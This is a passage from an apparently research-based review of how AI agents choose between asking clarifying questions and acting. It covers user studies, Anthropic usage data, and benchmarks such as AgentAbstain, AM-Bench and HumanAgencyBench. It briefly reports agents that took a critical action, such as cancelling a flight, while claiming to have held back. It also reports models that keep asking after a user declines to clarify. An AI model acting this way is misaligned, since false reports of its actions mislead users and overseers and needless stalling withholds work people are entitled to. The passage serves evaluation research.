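Adding questions saved about a third of the time, while most of the rise in confidence came from the step-by-step explanation. There were only 40 questions in all, about one per task. Participants reported no significant difference in mental demand, effort or feeling hurried, so a few well-chosen questions need not burden users who are already paying attention to the task.

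The evidence that answering a question improved the first script is less direct. Among people who answered questions, 62% got a correct script on the first attempt, compared with 66% for that version as a whole. This may be because harder tasks prompted more questions. Participants also had help that an office worker would lack, since they handed their scripts to an experimenter and could try again if a script was wrong.

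### Why people don't supply the revealing cases themselves

Questions and corrections would matter little if people reliably gave examples that ruled out the wrong programs. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked 39 people to teach six simple list operations, such as finding the largest number. Participants could give up to ten examples of each and received no feedback. The researchers then trained five program synthesis systems on the examples and counted the best result.

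An expert's examples were enough for a perfect program every time, but most participants' examples were not. On the task of recognizing sorted lists, only three of the 39 people gave examples from which any system learned a fully accurate program. One person gave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as sorted lists, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 as unsorted ones. From these, one system learned the rule that a list is sorted if its second number is at least as large as its first. Asking the person whether 1, 3, 2 is sorted would have exposed the mistake.

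A background in computer science made no significant difference to the overall results, and randomly generated examples worked at least as well as people's. Of 234 sets of examples, about 11 consistently taught a different rule, such as keeping the first few numbers instead of dropping them, and four contained a single mistake. Leaving out these errors improved the results, but the remaining examples were still insufficient, so errors were not the main problem.

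People who choose their own examples tend to give correct but uninformative ones. In Barnaby and colleagues' study, software chose informative inputs, and people got more than a third of the outputs wrong. The tasks are too different to compare error rates directly, but inputs that distinguish two programs may well be difficult for people.

Lee, Dugan and Bederson (2017), in *Towards Understanding Human Mistakes of Programming by Example*, found that inexperienced users also struggle to tell what is missing from their examples. Of the 246 mistakes they identified in the work of 30 people, 29 were sets of examples that left the operation ambiguous, and in 11 of those the person gave up without fixing the problem. People did better when the system explained the likely problem instead of only reporting how many programs it had found. When participants had to teach the system to pick out words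 longer than two letters, 93% succeeded with the explanations, compared with 27% without them.

### Wrong guesses that nobody sees

According to Mayer and colleagues, Walkenbach warned early on that Flash Fill's users could miss the exceptions, and wrote that the feature "can also lead to lots of bad data".

In Mayer and colleagues' study, a straightforward extraction from a biology log missed one of the five experiments, and overlooking a main record in that file could leave more than 140 values wrong. Participants left errors even though the researchers had asked them to make sure the results were correct. People who made more errors tended to be less confident, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, p = 0.07), so asking users whether they are sure would miss many mistakes. The program's questions seemed to make people more confident in the current results, but no more willing to trust the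 program on other files.

Reading the program is not a dependable check either. Le and colleagues observed that reading it did not give users enough confidence, even if they knew how to program. *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (2021), a study of 13 programmers, found that they misjudged what a synthesis tool could do. Someone who misjudges a tool may look for errors in the wrong places.

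How good must people be at spotting errors for guessing to be the better choice? Suppose a wrong guess about X wastes 10 minutes if nobody notices it, but only 1 minute if the user spots it at once. If the user notices a share d of wrong guesses, the expected cost of guessing is

0.4 × (d × 1 + (1 − d) × 10) = 4 − 3.6d.

Guessing takes less time than the 2.15 minutes for asking at 88.5% accuracy once the user notices more than about 51% of wrong guesses. But the user also has to check the right guesses, and if each check takes half a minute, that threshold rises to about 65%.

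Mayer and colleagues counted the errors that remained, not the ones people caught, so their study doesn't give a value for d. That value would also vary with the work. A user might notice nearly every mistake in four invoices but very few in a folder of 200.

### How often an agent asks and people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people and Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stop each other in ordinary use. People who had used it for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

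Experienced users also let it do more without asking permission. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This resembles letting a learner guess and then correcting it, which depends on people continuing to watch. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that less oversight gives agents more room to misread what users want.

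As tasks became more complex, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons follow.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
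|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
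| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly to clarify a request, though a choice of approaches may also concern something the user left unsaid. About a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, so counting every interruption as a wrong guess would greatly overstate how often people correct the agent's understanding.

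These data can't show whether the questions were needed. That would require comparing what happened after a question with what would have happened without it, as CLEAT does in simulated conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops. The counts also leave out wrong assumptions that users don't notice, because those turns look the same as turns in which Claude assumed correctly.

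Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude may have guessed better, or the staff may have checked its work less carefully. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours the first explanation, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded.

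Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions for concrete signs of success, such as passing tests or committed code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' ended with such signs. People who know a subject may be better at spotting and repairing a wrong guess. But the ratings of expertise depended partly on whether users corrected Claude, so some of this relationship is built into the measure. Anthropic also says it cannot observe what happened after a session or ask users whether they got what they wanted.

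Most of these sessions were programming work, where people can test the code by running it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. People in those fields might catch a smaller share of wrong guesses than programmers do, even if they interrupt the agent just as often.

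## How to test a learner's choice between asking and acting

The tester decides in advance what the user means, so a test can show whether an agent needed to ask, which records of ordinary use cannot. A good test measures four abilities separately: noticing that a case is ambiguous, asking a question that would settle it, using the answer, and acting without asking when the meaning is clear.

A learner can have some of these abilities without the others. One learner might notice that it doesn't know where to put invoice X, the small unpaid one, but ask only for "more details". Another might ask whether X belongs in Review, hear that it does, and still leave the next small unpaid invoice in the inbox. A third might handle X correctly but also ask about Z, the large unpaid invoice that every rule puts in Review. The third learner would have a perfect success rate despite its unnecessary question,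 and success rates wouldn't show that the other two failed for different reasons.

### Why one score misleads

Suppose a test has 50 clear tasks and 50 ambiguous ones. A learner always completes the clear tasks correctly, but it gets the ambiguous ones right half the time by guessing and 90% of the time after asking. A selective learner asks on 40 of the ambiguous tasks and, mistakenly, on 5 of the clear ones. On average, it completes 50 + 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 = 91 tasks correctly.

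| Policy | Successes | Questions | Right decisions about whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 95 | 100 | 50 |
| Never asks | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Asks selectively | 91 | 45 | 85 |

Each column has a different winner. Which policy is best for the user depends on the cost of a question. If one question costs as much as a successes, the value of a policy is

successes − a × questions.

Let a be the time a question takes divided by the time a mistake wastes. Always asking is best if a is below 4/55 (about 0.07), the selective policy is best between 4/55 and 16/45 (about 0.36), and never asking is best above 16/45. If a mistake wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 1, a is 0.1, so the selective policy is best. If the user is busy and a question takes 5 minutes, a is 0.5, so never asking is best. If a tester reports successes and questions separately, readers can apply their own value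 of a.

Counting successes also gives every failure the same weight, whether the learner misfiled an invoice or paid the wrong supplier. Small tests are noisy too. If task results are independent, the selective policy would by chance get more successes than always asking in roughly 8% of tests this size.

### Matched pairs in AgentAbstain

An agent that never acts would do well on a test made up only of doubtful cases. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, which makes it wrong to go ahead. The change might remove a necessary detail, make an action ambiguous or introduce conflicting evidence.

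The agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes at most p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

If a task would change something, such as a booking, software checks whether the agent took the critical action. A language model also judges whether the agent's final message refused or asked for clarification. Together, the checks catch agents that cancel a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Across the task versions where agents should have held back, 2.6% of runs combined a critical action with a claim to have held back. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 10% on tasks that would change something.

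The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but they differed in where they went wrong. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases where it should have acted and held back in 65.4% of those where it should not. Opus acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. On average, the models were much better at acting (80.6%) than at holding back (59.1%). Newer models may do better, but the difference between Gemini and Opus is still a reason to report the rates for acting and holding back separately.

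AgentAbstain gives refusing as much credit as asking. "I can't file this invoice" would score as well as "Do small unpaid invoices go in Review?" The test ends once the agent refuses or asks, so it doesn't measure whether the question was useful or whether the agent could have used the answer. It also doesn't account for the downside of holding back, which it always treats as the right choice in one version of each paired task. With a real user, guessing might be better if a mistake would be easy to undo.

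### Missing information in AM-Bench

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) vary the kind of information that is missing. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and the information it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs.

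The benchmark checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the constraints. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks.

| Information given | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
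| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The first row is essential because agents failed almost a quarter of the time even with complete information. Without that row, a tester might blame ambiguity for failures that have other causes. *LHAW* (2026) addresses this problem differently, by removing information only from long tasks that reference models have shown they can complete.

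When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full information, but none of those runs succeeded. A test that checked only whether agents finished would have missed these failures.

Agents running on the harness NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% for the other three harnesses, but nobody answered their questions. The last column estimates the results with answers by replacing the result of every run that included a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the information was complete. On this estimate, agents do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, although they did worse in the actual runs.

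The estimate assumes that any question would get the agent all the information it lacked, and that the agent would then do as well as if it had known from the start. A request for "more details" therefore scores as high as a precise question. The estimate also doesn't penalize questions for taking up the user's time.

When each run was repeated three times, agents using the Codex harness were more likely than those using NullClaw to succeed at least once (36.1% of cases versus 28.1%), but less likely to succeed all three times (9.7% versus 12.1%). This difference matters for workflows that people save and reuse.

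### The quality of the question in HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of an assistant's questions. The benchmark covers six ways an assistant can support people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions. It tests this with 500 simulated messages, each missing crucial information. A language model grades each response, starting at 10 points and deducting points for faults, such as 4 points if the questions miss the most important gap.

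The 25 models averaged 24.2%. Twelve of the older ones scored below 10%, while the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit, lowered its score. A test that uses only one wording could therefore be misleading about how often a model asks.

The researchers also had 468 people rate a sample of responses across all six behaviours. The language model's ratings agreed with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) better than individual people's ratings agreed with the average of the other raters (0.32). The model's scores are therefore at least as dependable as one person's, but people differ a good deal on what makes a good response.

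Every message in this part is missing needed information, so a model that always asks a good question can get full marks. The test also ends after one response. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions, and they warn developers not to try to maximize the score.

| Ability | AgentAbstain | AM-Bench | HumanAgencyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
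| Noticing ambiguity | Yes, but refusing counts as asking | Yes | Yes |
| Asking a useful question | No | No | Yes |
| Using the answer | No | Estimated only | No |
| Acting when the meaning is clear | Yes | Yes | No |

*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) contains 419 ambiguous tasks made by removing information from programming problems. It supplies one key question and its true answer for each gap, so a tester can score a model's questions separately from the code it writes after receiving the answers.

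### Whether simulated users behave like people

When a test includes answers to the learner's questions, a simulated user usually gives them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people, using the same customer service agent and the same 165 tasks.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The simulators were more cooperative than people and supplied more information at the start. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulator would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, so the agent had less to ask about.

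Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of how closely user simulators resemble people into a 100-point index. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. In a small trial, they told one simulator about the differences they had found between simulators and people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

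Simulated users can make a task look harder or easier than it is with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of the Americans. The first gap may partly reflect chance, because the researchers chose those tasks because the agent had failed them in simulation.

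The simulator also matched some groups of users more closely than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that is accurate for one group may therefore be less accurate for another.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether user simulators followed their instructions. Changing only the simulator moved the same agent's average score from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator had broken its instructions. The most common fault was giving information too early, as when one simulator opened with its name and phone number.

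On average, this fault lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points, but it also led the agent to ask 0.26 fewer questions in successful conversations. This is a serious problem for a test of asking, because the score barely changes even though the agent no longer has to find out what it needs to know.

Users can also be unhelpful or wrong. One kind of user in *ClarifyMT-Bench* refuses to clarify, and the model should then answer anyway. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did this only 14.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was very good at asking again after unhelpful replies, answered after a refusal only 35.6% of the time. A test with only cooperative users would reward such persistence without showing that it can annoy people.

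The conversations in that benchmark were fixed in advance, so a confusing question could not cause a bad reply. Real users answer some questions less accurately than others, as the students who tried Socrates did. A realistic simulator should therefore make more mistakes on harder questions instead of using one error rate for all questions.

The learner should not use the same model of the user as the simulator, because it could then predict the simulator's answers better than a person's. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR against a simulator that differed from its internal model of the user.

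### A test for demonstrations

In a test with demonstrations, a simulated user can answer the learner's questions from a hidden rule, as in the training recipe, which also stops the user from volunteering information. Suppose the rule is "over $10,000". The tester prepares two sets of demonstrations that are as similar as possible. In the ambiguous set, the user moves unpaid invoices for $12,400 and $15,000 to Review. In the clear set, the user moves the $12,400 invoice but looks at an unpaid $300 invoice and leaves it in the inbox, which rules out both "unpaid" and "every invoice".

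The learner then receives either a new invoice on which the original three rules disagree or one on which they agree.

| Demonstrations | X: small, unpaid | Z: large, unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A question may be worthwhile | Move to Review |
| Clear | Leave in the inbox | Move to Review |

Only one of the four combinations, a small invoice after ambiguous demonstrations, can justify a question. A learner that asks about every small invoice will ask needlessly after the clear demonstrations, and one that asks whenever the demonstrations are ambiguous will ask needlessly about Z. Some ambiguous sets should also contain an invoice that the user left in the inbox but that rules out only the rule "every invoice", such as a small paid one. Otherwise, the learner could pass by treating any invoice left in the inbox as a sign that the rule is clear.

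Whether a learner should ask about an unclear case, guess, or leave it for the user depends on how much time is lost to a question, a mistake or unfinished work. The tester should state these times and vary them enough that each choice is sometimes the best. The learner's score is the total time lost, which the tester can compare with an ideal learner's score.

The ideal learner knows how often the test uses each rule, so the test must either give the actual learner that information or use each rule about as often as real offices do. Otherwise, a learner with sensible expectations about offices could lose points because the test uses different frequencies. Chan and Cotterell raise a similar concern about their hidden functions, which may not be the programs that people would find most plausible.

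To find out why a learner fails, the tester can run each ambiguous case under several conditions. Suppose the learner is right 60% of the time when it can't ask questions, 75% when it asks one question of its choice, 95% when it is given the answer to the best question, and 98% when the demonstrations are clear. Most of the errors it makes after asking its own question then come from choosing the wrong question rather than misusing the answer. The tester can also let the learner decide whether to ask, to see if it asks at the right times.

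Some simulated users should answer wrongly, say they don't know, or tell the learner to use its best guess. A learner that knows how often users reply in these ways should sometimes leave X for the user instead of asking.

The test also needs hidden rules that the learner hasn't considered, such as "invoices from new suppliers". If the learner is a program synthesizer, the tester can choose a rule that its language can't express. A language model has no fixed list of rules, but the tester can choose ones that it rarely suggests when asked for possible interpretations. If Z comes from an established supplier and the learner files it wrongly, the tester learns little about its asking policy, because all the rules it considered agreed on where Z should go. The tester learns more after the user moves Z back, when the learner might keep using a rule that the correction contradicted or ask why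 Z doesn't belong in Review.

Finally, the test should include real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then checking whether the ranking holds when people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and level of difficulty. Participants in their study acted out goals the researchers had assigned. In a test of learning from demonstrations, participants should instead bring their own work and record two or three cases. Before the learner starts, they could also decide what should happen to 20 more cases, judging a few of them twice. These decisions would replace the hidden rule, and the repeated ones would show how consistent each person is.

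CodeARC, the benchmark that Chan and Cotterell used, is one of the closest existing tests of this choice. A learner sees one or ten examples of what a hidden Python function does, and can request more until it has seen 30. Software then looks for inputs on which the learner's program and the hidden function give different results. Chan and Cotterell used a version with generic function names, so the names gave no clues. They also tested a learner that returned its most probable program without asking anything, which showed how much the questions helped.

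But the answers in CodeARC are always right, and Chan and Cotterell leave unreliable users to future work. Their comparison also doesn't vary the penalty for mistakes or let the learner leave a case to the user. The Socrates tests start from two demonstrations and check the final program more strictly, but their automated user never makes a mistake either. The flight-booking test by Dong and colleagues also starts from a user's past choices, and it varies the penalty for asking. AgentAbstain pairs ambiguous instructions with clear ones, but none of these three tests does this with demonstrations of the same rule.
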